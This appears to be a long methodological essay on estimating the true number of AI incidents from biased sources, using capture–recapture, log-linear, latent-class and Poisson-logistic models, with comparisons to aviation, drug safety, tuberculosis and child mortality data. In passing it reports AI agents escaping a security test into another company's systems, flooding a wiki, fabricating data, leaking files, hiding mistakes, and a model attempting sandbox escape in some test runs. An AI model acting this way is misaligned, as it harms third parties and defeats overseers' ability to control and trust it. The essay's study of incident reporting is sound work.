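The number of incidents an organisation reports depends on how hard it looks for them, as well as on its willingness to publish. Suppose one company has 1,000 incidents in a year, notices 2% of them and publishes all 20. Its competitor has 500, notices 40% and publishes all 200. The competitor appears to have ten times as many incidents, although it had half as many.

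Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method at OpenAI in which reasoning models search real conversations for failures nobody had thought to test for, using users' responses as a clue. A company that publishes what such a search finds will have more to report than one that never ran it. If customers and journalists treat the longer list as a sign of danger, the company has a reason to search less next year or to publish less of what it finds.

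### What companies disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed first and, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, puts the delay at several weeks. On either account, OpenAI could not have reported the breach when it happened, even if it had wanted to.

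California already had a reporting law, but a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). LawAI, a legal research group, found that only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and doubted that the breach fitted it. A tally of mandatory reports to California would therefore have left out one of the year's best-known AI incidents. The details came from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom it gave limited access. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. OpenAI had originally opposed the law but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

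More cases followed once people started looking. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers soon identified similar incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. In early September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The episode counts as one incident or roughly 17,000, depending on whether each post is counted separately.

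GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Its list of sources does not include existing reporting laws. Authorities did know of at least one incident, because OpenAI had notified EU officials about the Hugging Face breach. But a model built on public counts would have had to rely on voluntary disclosures and outside discoveries.

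On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. This included agents making up data, moving files onto the public internet without permission and hiding their mistakes. Fried and Sabin (2026) mention in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. If this internal process works, the company will learn of more incidents, so detection will change at the same time as disclosure.

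Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported a far larger number in *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios that relies on unnamed sources. According to the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. It defines an incident very broadly, as any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total mixes internal tests with real use, and successful attempts to get around safeguards with failed ones. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

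The number also depends on how much the companies test. Mills notes that they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts and two million would produce 30,000, with no change in the model. The figure of tens of thousands is good evidence that companies see much more than they publish, but it is not a rate, and most of what it counts would not be an AI incident in a database that requires harm or near harm.

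### What a bias term for one company would have inferred

Before September, OpenAI's disclosures would have provided very few entries for a statistical model. If the model used a constant reporting rate for the company, the lack of disclosures would have counted as evidence that few incidents had occurred. But the wiki episode had already happened, and OpenAI had not disclosed it.

The release in September would then have looked like a sudden deterioration. Suppose a company had published one report every six months and now publishes six in the same period. If the expected count were still one, six or more reports would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand half-years, so the model has to attribute the jump to a change in the true rate, the capture probability or both. If the bias term is constant and each company has its own true rate, the model estimates that the company's incidents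 rose about sixfold. If the rate and the bias can both move, with steps of the same typical size, the model divides the jump equally on the log scale and estimates that incidents and the capture probability each rose 2.4-fold.

A modeller who knows about the new policy can give the company a new bias term from 16 September. This avoids the false alarm, but the company's counts then cannot show whether its true rate differed before and after that date. Only later reports under the same policy could show a trend.

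Dating the six reports by when OpenAI observed the behaviour, instead of when they were published, would not remove the jump. Earlier months would still reflect the old disclosure practice, so the chart would show a rise starting in spring.

The size of the bias term also depends on which incidents count towards the true total. Suppose 10,000 of the incidents in the Axios report were OpenAI's and came from the same six months. Six published reports would then mean a bias term of −7.4. If a stricter definition left only 12 incidents, the term would be −0.7. Both totals are invented, but the true total under either definition is about as uncertain as they are.

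### What companies tell their investors

Besides any voluntary statements, companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their *material* risks in public filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be held legally liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* tests how far AI harms appear in these filings.

The study linked its 9,001 merged incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. It could compare filings from before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. A language model sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100. An incident counted as *missed* if the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before the event or in the next filing.

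Half of the incidents, 950 of the 1,901, were missed. The share missed was 33% for system failures, such as false output or software that breaks under unusual conditions, and 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation. The rates probably differ because a crash can lead to a lawsuit against the company, while damage to public debate rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

A warning about a type of risk discloses much less than a report of an incident. The company itself reported the event in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. If used to count incidents, the filings would have a bias term of about −4.1 relative to incidents that were already public, and a more negative one relative to all incidents.

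The legal standard also ties reporting to the amount of harm. A company can leave out incidents while they are too small to matter to investors, but must mention them once they threaten its finances. The capture probability would then jump as harm crossed a threshold, which would be higher for a larger company. This could explain why Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of its 72. Tesla, whose business depends heavily on driver assistance, had done so before 93% of its incidents.

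Disclosure has also become more common. The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Incidents whose type of risk appeared in the filings rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while missed incidents stayed between roughly 25 and 35 a quarter. Counting only the incidents whose risk type was disclosed would have shown growth of 250%, although the total number of matched incidents only about doubled. The study cannot separate the possible causes, but disclosure of many risk types rose together after ChatGPT's release.

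The study can't show what companies disclose about events that no journalist found. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The share of incidents missed depends on how finely the risks are sorted. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The study measured disclosures, not costs, so a missed incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept quiet about the cost.

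### Two older reporting systems

Aviation and medicine have collected voluntary reports for decades. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangerous situations, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

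Even with this protection, NASA warns users that the reports are not a random sample and can't show how common a problem is. At best, a count gives a minimum for the number of events. The protection may also distort the counts, because a pilot who thinks the regulator has noticed a mistake has more to gain from the waiver than one whose mistake nobody saw. Better surveillance could therefore increase reports even if pilots flew as before.

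The US drug regulator, the FDA, keeps a database of suspected side effects, long known as FAERS. Drug makers must pass on the reports they receive, but doctors and patients choose whether to make one. The FDA warns that a report does not prove that the drug caused the problem, that it does not receive a report for every event, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market both influence reporting. It concludes that the data cannot be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Regulators still find both systems valuable, because a few detailed reports can reveal an unknown hazard.

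### When one side conceals and the other investigates

*Strategic Reporting* (Gibilisco and Steinberg, 2023) uses game theory to study why adding an independent watchdog may reduce selective disclosure less than expected. Its subject is war, and its motivating cases are the Indian government's conflict with Maoist rebels and US drone strikes.

In their model, a government knows whether an act of violence was illegitimate, for example because it killed civilians. If it was, the government either admits it or stays silent. A watchdog then decides how much effort to put into investigating, which may produce proof. The public withdraws some support after illegitimate violence, and more if it learns of a cover-up.

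The government always, sometimes or never admits illegitimate violence, depending on the circumstances. It is more honest if the public strongly dislikes cover-ups, if investigations cost less, or if the government cares about long-term support. When investigations cost more, the watchdog investigates less and the government, with less to fear, conceals more, so both sources miss more of the violence. Gibilisco and Steinberg conclude that the two sources' underreporting should be positively correlated across conflicts, and that combining the sources will therefore do little to correct it. The sources have a common bias even though they share no newspaper articles or informants.

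However, the correlation depends on how the conflicts differ. If they differ in how much the public dislikes cover-ups, the biases move in opposite directions, because a watchdog facing an honest government has less to expose and makes less effort. With one set of values from the paper, the watchdog proves 40% of illegitimate acts when the government never admits any, and 33% when it admits them all.

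The equations also show how reporting can depend on the true rate. When the government admits some acts and hides others, it can hide only so many before silence becomes suspicious. The share of cover-ups among the silent cases therefore stays the same, no matter how common illegitimate violence is. That share is 10% in the following calculation, which uses these equations.

| Per 1,000 acts of violence | 200 illegitimate | 400 illegitimate |
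|---|---|---|
| Government admits | 111 | 333 |
| Government hides | 89 | 67 |
| Watchdog proves | 70 | 136 |

Illegitimate violence doubles but the government's admissions triple, so a model with a constant bias term for the government would overestimate the increase. The watchdog's count follows the trend much better because it almost doubles, although it includes only about a third of the illegitimate acts.

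An AI developer could take the place of the government in Gibilisco and Steinberg's model, and outside researchers could take the place of the watchdog. The analogy is imperfect because the government in the model always knows what happened, whereas OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach after the victim had detected it. Gibilisco and Steinberg also did not test the model on data. The model is useful here because it shows that a company's incentives can push the count in either direction, so a modeller can't simply assume that $\eta$ is positive.

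### Can protection or a legal duty help?

Reporting rules can weaken the link between the true rate of incidents and the share reported, but how much they weaken it depends on both detection and disclosure. Suppose a company's incidents rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year, and it detects half of them in both years. If it voluntarily discloses 40% of the detected incidents in the first year and 20% in the second, the reported count stays at 200. If a law makes it disclose 90% in both years, the count rises from 450 to 900, which correctly shows that incidents doubled but is still less than half the true number each year.

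The benefit disappears if the law discourages companies from looking for incidents. If detection fell from 50% to 25% in the second year, the count would stay at 450. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest.

GovAI's proposals address both detection and disclosure. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trying *safe harbours*, which limit the penalties for what a company reports itself. Experience in aviation suggests that such protection can produce many more reports without making them a representative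 sample.

Verification would help show whether companies comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. Such checks could keep the disclosure rate steady, but only for incidents that leave a trace in the company's records. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have no such records. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy the models.

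## What does matching incidents across databases add?

Matching individual entries across two databases shows how many incidents they share. Suppose database A lists 400 incidents and database B lists 1,000, and every entry is a real incident. The counts alone establish that at least 1,000 incidents occurred, because B could include all of A's. If matching shows that only 200 appear in both, at least 1,200 occurred.

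The overlap can also be used to estimate how many incidents both databases missed. A lists 200 of B's 1,000 incidents, or 20%. If A also lists 20% of all incidents, its 400 entries imply 2,000 incidents in total, of which 800 are in neither database. Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture*. If they tag and release 400 fish in a lake, and 200 of the 1,000 fish they catch later have tags, they estimate that the lake holds 2,000 fish.

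Let $n_{11}$ be the number of incidents in both lists, $n_{10}$ the number only in A, $n_{01}$ the number only in B, and $n_{00}$ the unknown number in neither. If the lists are independent, the odds of being in A are the same for incidents that B lists and for those it misses:

$$\frac{n_{11}}{n_{01}} = \frac{n_{10}}{n_{00}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{00} = \frac{n_{10}\,n_{01}}{n_{11}} = \frac{200 \times 800}{200} = 800.$$

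Besides independence, the formula requires that both lists cover the same period, use the same definition of an incident and contain only real incidents, each listed once. The matching must also be correct. If all this holds, chance adds little uncertainty, and the 95% interval runs from about 1,825 to 2,175.

### How dependence changes the estimate

The *odds ratio* measures how strongly two lists depend on each other. An odds ratio of 4 means that the odds of being in A are four times as high for incidents in B as for other incidents. The number of unseen incidents is then

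$$n_{00} = \text{odds ratio} \times \frac{n_{10}\,n_{01}}{n_{11}}.$$

| Odds ratio | In neither list | All incidents | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 800 | 2,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 3,200 | 4,400 | 9% | 23% |
| 10 | 8,000 | 9,200 | 4% | 11% |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. Matching provides three numbers, but there are four unknowns: the true total, the two capture probabilities and the odds ratio. The modeller has to supply one of them.

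The odds ratio for AI databases is probably above 1, which makes the independence estimate too low. One reason is that the databases probably draw on many of the same articles, so a single article can lead several of them to list the same incident.

Copying has a similar effect. Suppose 2,000 incidents occurred and the lists were independent until A's editors copied 100 incidents from B. A now has 500 entries and shares 300 with B, so the formula gives 500 × 1,000 / 300, or about 1,667. Something like this may happen in practice, since AIAAIC submits incidents to the AI Incident Database.

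If some incidents are easier to notice than others, two lists will be dependent even if their editors never read each other's work. Suppose there are 1,000 prominent incidents, each with a 50% chance of entering either list, and 10,000 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each list would have 1,000 entries, and the two would share 275. The formula would then estimate about 3,600 incidents, roughly a third of the true 11,000, even though the lists are independent within each group.

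Applying the formula to each group separately would give the correct answer, 1,000 plus 10,000. But this requires knowing which incidents are prominent, and incidents within a group can still differ in how noticeable they are. The overlap can't be used to detect such differences, because 3,636 equally noticeable incidents would produce the same data. The statistician William Link showed in 2003 that this is a general problem. Reasonable models of how the chance of capture varies between animals can predict nearly identical observations from populations of very different sizes, so larger samples do not show which model is right.

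Dependence can also be negative, for example if one team looks for incidents that others miss, or if two lists cover different languages. The overlap is then unusually small and the estimate too high. Negative dependence may affect some local incidents, but the positive dependence created by shared news coverage seems likely to matter more overall.

### Incidents that no list could catch

In the earlier example of AI errors in medical records, 80 of 10,000 errors reached the press, and two databases listed 40 and 20 of them. If they chose independently among the published cases, they would share about 10. Capture–recapture then gives

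$$\frac{40 \times 20}{10} = 80.$$

Matching improves on the two separate counts because the overlap shows that the databases captured 50% and 25% of the published cases. However, the estimate is only 80 because it covers only incidents that had some chance of entering the databases. Matching does not remove the common bias of −4.8, which comes from the filters before publication.

Across all 10,000 errors, the odds ratio between the two databases is about 330, so the values of 4 and 10 in the table are not extreme. But a plausible odds ratio is hard to guess when some incidents could never reach a database. It is clearer to estimate how many incidents could have reached one, and then to estimate separately how many could not, which requires evidence from outside the databases.

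### What a third list can and cannot test

Suppose a third database, C, lists 600 incidents, including 300 that are in neither A nor B.

| | In both A and B | Only in A | Only in B | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 100 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Not in C | 100 | 150 | 650 | Unknown |

We can now test whether A and B are independent among C's incidents. If they are, the formula predicts that 50 × 150 / 100 = 75 of those incidents should be in neither A nor B. The actual number is 300, so the odds ratio is 4. If the odds ratio is also 4 outside C, 3,900 incidents are missing from all three lists and the total is 5,400. If it is 1 outside C, the total is 2,475, and if it is 10, the total is 11,250. The seven known counts are compatible with all three totals.

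*Log-linear models* make the assumption explicit by expressing the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of a constant, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists and a term for all three together. That makes eight terms for seven counts, so modellers usually set the three-way term to zero, which is equivalent to assuming that the odds ratio between A and B does not depend on C. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) found that its estimators performed well in simulations where this assumption was true, but we can't test the assumption using real counts.

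The assumption is doubtful for three databases built on news. Every incident in C has reached the press, so the odds ratio among C's incidents leaves out the effect of press coverage. Outside C, most incidents never reached the press, and the odds ratio is much higher. In the medical-record example, if the cases in a third news database were drawn independently from the published ones, the first two databases would show no dependence among those cases, so the model would fit perfectly and again give 80.

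*Latent-class models* assume that incidents belong to hidden classes, such as prominent and obscure, and that the lists are independent within each class. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) proves that a model with a fixed number of classes is identified only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Two classes need four lists, so the three main AI collections support only one class, which means assuming that the lists are fully independent.

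Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show more broadly that every such estimate needs an assumption about how the seen cases relate to the unseen ones. Models with different assumptions can fit the data identically and still give arbitrarily different totals.

One example is the number of civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Four lists, three from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, together contained 4,400 deaths. The American Bar Association's list had 1,528 of them and Human Rights Watch's had 685, with 108 in common. If these two lists were independent, the estimated total would be 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691 deaths. A log-linear model of all four lists, with the four-way interaction term set to zero, gives 16,941.

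Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because they can defend its assumption. The two organisations interviewed refugees in similar regions and did not try to include or exclude each other's witnesses. The higher figure's assumption, with four lists, concerns ratios of odds ratios, which hardly anyone can judge. When the researchers allowed for moderate dependence between the two organisations' lists, an odds ratio of about 1.4 raised the estimate to 12,942, and one of about 2 was enough to reach the higher figure.

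They advise publishing no estimate if no assumption can be justified. A similar look at how the AI databases gather incidents gives reasons to reject independence, but no basis for assuming a particular odds ratio instead.

### A recent application: deaths in the central Mediterranean

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many migrants died on the sea route between 2014 and 2025. It starts from a single database, the Missing Migrants Project of the UN's migration agency, which had recorded 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths.

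To obtain several lists, they sorted the sources the project had noted for each incident into four groups, each serving as one list: international organisations, governments, aid groups and the media. International organisations reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, aid groups 17% and governments 11%. An incident with both a UN report and a newspaper article is on two lists.

The latent-class model assumes that incidents fall into hidden classes, and that the chance of appearing in each list and the distribution of deaths per incident differ between classes. One class might be sinkings of small boats far from Europe, and another might be large shipwrecks that many organisations report. The mix of classes can change between summer and winter and from year to year. The model also imputes a number of deaths for each missed incident, so it can estimate deaths as well as incidents.

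| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,170 to 2,952 | 53% to 72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922 to 41,413 | 62% to 81% |

Incidents with few deaths had a slightly above 60% chance of being recorded, and large ones had about a 75% chance. A simpler model that treated the lists as independent mostly gave totals in the lower part of these intervals, as one would expect if an incident on one list is more likely to be on another.

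The intervals are probably too narrow, because the model allows up to 100 classes while four lists can identify only two. The prior, which favours few classes, therefore helps to determine the totals. Zens and Sigman tried 243 other priors and got similar results, but every version assumes that the lists are independent within a class. They acknowledge that the assumptions cannot be tested, and that any remaining positive dependence would make the estimates too low. For example, a boat that sank without survivors, wreckage or witnesses could not appear on any of the four lists.

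Zens and Sigman also point out that one team collected all the reports. If the team stopped noting sources once it had one or two, the lists would seem to overlap less than they do. They expect this to lower their estimate of missed incidents, but in the two-list formula a smaller overlap raises the estimate, so the direction of this error seems uncertain.

Researchers could try the same approach on the AI Incident Database, whose entries can link to news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. But its editors may not add every report about an incident they already have.

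### Errors in matching

Capture–recapture is very sensitive to matching errors because it divides by the overlap. In the first example, A and B shared 200 incidents. Missing 50 of those matches raises the estimate from 2,000 to 400 × 1,000 / 150, or about 2,667, while adding 50 false matches lowers it to 1,600. Either error changes the number of distinct incidents in the two lists by only 50, so matching that is accurate enough to count those incidents may not be accurate enough to estimate how many are missing from both lists.

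Duplicates and false entries usually raise the estimate. If B contained 200 extra entries that matched nothing in A, the formula would give 2,400. National statistics offices face similar errors when they estimate a population from official registers. *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size* (Brown, Matechou and colleagues, 2026) mentions that statisticians in Australia and Ireland have dealt with these errors by removing implausible records and allowing for the probability that links between records were correct.

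AI incidents are harder to match than people are, because two databases can split the same event, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, into different numbers of entries. When they do, there is no correct number of matches. Agarwal and Nene also found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database use different data fields.

*Whose Risks Count?* matched entries from the three main collections by first joining those that shared a news article or an AI Incident Database number. It then grouped entries with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to determine which ones described the same incident.

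Dates can cause missed matches, because the OECD's monitor uses the date of the news report while the AI Incident Database uses the date of the incident. When both the start of the harm and a database's own date were known, the database's date was typically 117 days later. Further checks may find some of the missed matches, but the language model kept entries separate when a match was uncertain. That is sensible for a catalogue, since a false match removes an incident, but it would raise a capture–recapture estimate.

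Software can speed up the matching. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could find the incident that a report describes, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by their similarity to the report. Using the full text as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, and more training data improved them further.

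This is useful for an editor who wants a short list of candidates. But every report in the test belonged to a known incident. Capture–recapture depends as much on recognising entries that have no match as on finding matches. Russo and colleagues also worked within one database, where editors had already decided what counts as one incident.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to decide which of 895 social media reports described the same event. Their software grouped similar posts, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They warn that the method could miss duplicates and merge separate incidents.

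### No estimate for AI incidents yet

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incident databases, at least among research preprints. The closest data concern government AI systems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compared national inventories with an international repository. For Norway, 48 systems appeared in both, making up 26.8% of the national inventory and 73.8% of the repository's Norwegian entries. The lists therefore had about 179 and 65 entries, and the two-list capture–recapture formula gives an estimate of about 242 systems in total.

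For France, the lists had about 120 and 80 entries but shared only 17, so the formula gives a total of about 565. The overlap alone does not show whether France has many more unlisted systems than Norway or whether the two French lists cover different kinds of system.

The merged data in *Whose Risks Count?* could be a starting point for estimating the number of AI incidents. They include 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC and 6,129 found only in the OECD's monitor. We would also need to know how many of the 2,872 were in the monitor. If 1,000 were, the independence formula would give about 20,500 incidents since 2016, and if 2,000 were, about 11,700. Duplicates left in the monitor would make these figures too high, and shared news coverage would make them too low.

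## What outside information can fix the level?

Counts show how sources differ, and matching incidents across sources shows how much they overlap, but neither shows how many incidents had no chance of entering any source. To fix the level of the true rate, a modeller needs an *anchor*, meaning outside information such as a complete register, a random survey or an audit. One anchor can serve every source that covers the same incidents, because the counts already give the ratios between those sources. Researchers in other fields have used anchors for years, though some of their methods would suit AI incidents better than others.

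### A prior from earlier studies: tuberculosis in Brazil

Brazil requires every tuberculosis case to be reported, but some never reach the national system. Stoner and colleagues estimated the true number of cases from 2012 to 2014 in 557 regions, none of which had complete counts. To fix the overall level, they used a World Health Organization estimate of the share of cases detected nationwide. That estimate came from inventory studies, which check how many patients known from other records also appear in the official register. The estimated detection rate was 91% in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014, with 95% intervals running from about 75% to nearly 100%.

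Stoner and colleagues used these figures to set a prior for the average reporting rate $p$. They put the prior on the *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and centred it on 2, which corresponds to a rate of 88%. The intervals suggested a spread of 0.4. In simulations, however, a prior that narrow made the model's intervals for the true counts unreliable when the centre was wrong by more than about 0.5, as it would be if the real rate were below 82%. They therefore chose a spread of 0.6, which gives a 95% range from 70% to 96%.

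According to the fitted model, tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. The model was also used to estimate how reporting differed between regions, with the share of patients who start treatment within a day taken as a sign of a well-run programme. Where fewer than 10% of patients started within a day, the estimated probability that a case was reported was about two thirds of that in regions where more than 90% did.

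This worked partly because reporting was nearly complete. The corrected total is the count divided by the reporting rate, so it varies by a factor of only 1.4 across the prior's range. A prior with the same spread around a reporting rate of 1% would run from 0.3% to 3.2%, and the corrected total would vary tenfold. For AI incidents, even a good prior study would therefore leave a wide interval.

In another simulation, Stoner and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the uncertainty. Narrowing the prior helped, but adding some counts known to be complete helped more, without the risk of a confident but wrong estimate.

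### Variables that explain reporting

Stoner and colleagues used a version of the *Poisson-logistic model*, which many researchers have applied to under-reported counts. In its basic form, one equation describes how many events occur and another describes what share people report:

$$\log\lambda_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha x_i, \qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta w_i.$$

Here $i$ is a region, an industry or a month. The variable $x_i$ predicts occurrence, $w_i$ predicts reporting, and the recorded count averages $\lambda_i p_i$. Could a good choice of $w_i$ separate $\lambda_i$ from $p_i$ without a prior?

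Papadopoulos and Santos Silva found a serious obstacle, which Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, set out. Every solution of the model has a mirror image that fits equally well. If $a_i$ stands for $\beta_0+\beta w_i$, then

$$e^{\alpha_0+\alpha x_i}\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{1+e^{a_i}} = e^{\alpha_0+\alpha x_i+a_i}\,\frac{e^{-a_i}}{1+e^{-a_i}}.$$

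On the right, the reporting probability is now $1-p_i$, and the variable that explained reporting now also explains occurrence. In the invented example below, $w_i$ measures how many journalists cover an industry.

| Journalists | Count | Original solution | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 100 | 1,000 incidents, 10% reported | 111 incidents, 90% reported |
| Some | 200 | 1,000 incidents, 20% reported | 250 incidents, 80% reported |
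| Many | 500 | 1,000 incidents, 50% reported | 1,000 incidents, 50% reported |

The original solution and its mirror image give the same counts. In the original, the number of journalists increases reporting but is unrelated to how many incidents occur. In the mirror image, industries with many journalists have nine times as many incidents as those with few, and report a smaller share of them.

Papadopoulos and Santos Silva offer two remedies. One is to rule out the mirror image using the known direction of an effect, for example that journalists make reporting more likely. The other is to use a variable that affects reporting but not occurrence. The mirror image requires that variable in both equations, so leaving it out of the occurrence equation rules out the mirror image. But if the variable is closely correlated with others that do affect occurrence, the two solutions will fit the data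 almost equally well.

Even then, the estimates can be very imprecise. Brennan and colleagues studied a simple case with one variable in each equation and no constants $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, which means that the model already knows the overall level. They proved that any unbiased estimate of $\beta$ has a variance of at least

$$\frac{2\beta^2}{M},$$

where $M$ is the expected number of events that occur across the whole data set. The standard error therefore grows in proportion to $\beta$. Strong effects are usually easier to detect than weak ones, but here a stronger effect also brings a larger error. Brennan and colleagues simulated data sets of 50 points with values of $\beta$ from −5 to 5, and zero was always inside the 95% interval. A modeller with such data could not tell whether the variable increased or decreased reporting.

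### Two tests on hospital data

Brennan and colleagues then tested the model on real data where they knew the true total. They took US records of injuries from violence, gave the model only the patients admitted to hospital, and used it to estimate the total including outpatients. The share admitted corresponds to the reporting probability. They required this share to be higher for men than for women and added a mild prior that pulled it towards 50%.

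The estimated admitted share was too high for both sexes, and its interval covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Brennan and colleagues still consider the estimated injury rate reasonable, and it fitted the full data much better than a model that ignored under-reporting. But the data determine the product of the total and the admitted share, so if the estimated share is too high, the estimated total must be too low.

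The second test, on diabetes care, went much better. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the model scored 749. A model given all the visits scored 450, and one with no correction for under-reporting scored 37,400. But Brennan and colleagues had pulled the average share of hospital admissions towards its true value of 1%. They had also chosen the equations in both tests after looking at the full data. The diabetes result is therefore good evidence that the method works when someone supplies the level, but we can learn little from it about whether the method can find the level itself.

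In a synthetic example from the same paper, the model fit the recorded counts about equally well with and without helpful priors, but only some versions correctly separated occurrence from reporting. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a model has separated the two correctly.

### Is media attention a suitable variable for AI?

Media attention, which one proposal mentioned earlier would measure with Google searches, is a problematic choice for $w_i$ because it also responds to harm. Suppose a faulty model release doubles the number of incidents, news about AI failures doubles as a result, and the database's count doubles too. A statistical model in which attention affects only reporting can attribute the whole increase to publicity and estimate no change in harm.

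Attention can also change harm. Other criminals can learn a new scam from a widely read story about it, or the story can push a company to fix its product. Attention and incidents both rise when more people use AI, so any error in the exposure figures will make attention appear to predict harm.

Putting a variable in the wrong equation can make estimates less accurate than leaving it out. In a simulation, Stoner and colleagues swapped two variables, using the reporting variable to explain occurrence and the occurrence variable to explain reporting. The model then predicted the true counts worse than a model with no variables. They suggest omitting a variable when its role is in real doubt.

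The database's own working conditions would probably be a better choice. An editor going on leave or a funding cut that reduces staff hours lowers the number of incidents entered without changing the number that occur. Staff hours would fail the same test as media attention, though, if they rose because there was more to enter. Such a variable could help estimate how much capture has changed, but it would help little with the level when capture is low. Doubling the staff might double the count, and the modeller still wouldn't know whether capture had gone from 1% to 2% or from 0.1% to 0.2%.

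### A complete series: child mortality

The United Nations estimates how many of every 1,000 children die before age five in each of 194 countries. *Global estimation of child mortality using a Bayesian B-spline Bias-reduction model* (Alkema and New, 2014) describes the model behind these estimates, which shares much with a model of AI incidents. It uses a spline for the true rate in each country and gives data series from surveys and censuses their own bias terms, with partial pooling among series of the same type. The data include about 1,100 series in all.

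Some countries have data reliable enough to fix the level. The Netherlands has data since 1940 from a system that records all births and deaths, so the model includes no bias term for this series and allows only for chance variation. Where a country has both reliable registration and surveys, the registration data show how far off each survey was. In Pakistan, for example, the estimates follow the sample registration system and imply that a 2006–2007 survey understated child deaths.

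But 60 countries had no registration data, so their level depends on what the model assumes about surveys in which women list their children. For the main international programme, the Demographic and Health Surveys, Alkema and New used a prior that puts the average bias at about −1.2%, give or take one percentage point. They took this prior from an analysis of the previous round of UN estimates, so an error in the earlier level could persist in the new one.

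Individual surveys can be much further off. If the true figure were 100 deaths per 1,000 births, the results of one type of survey would range from about 87 to 143 because of bias alone. These errors are still small compared with those of an AI incident database that might capture 5% or 0.05% of incidents. Assuming that surveys are right on average does little harm when most are off by less than half, but the same assumption about news-based databases could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

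Alkema and New also used data from incomplete registers. Moldova's register misses some deaths, but it appeared to show a real stall in progress during the early 1990s. The model therefore treats two observations from that period as the true rate multiplied by the same unknown completeness, which could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The observations then inform the trend without affecting the level.

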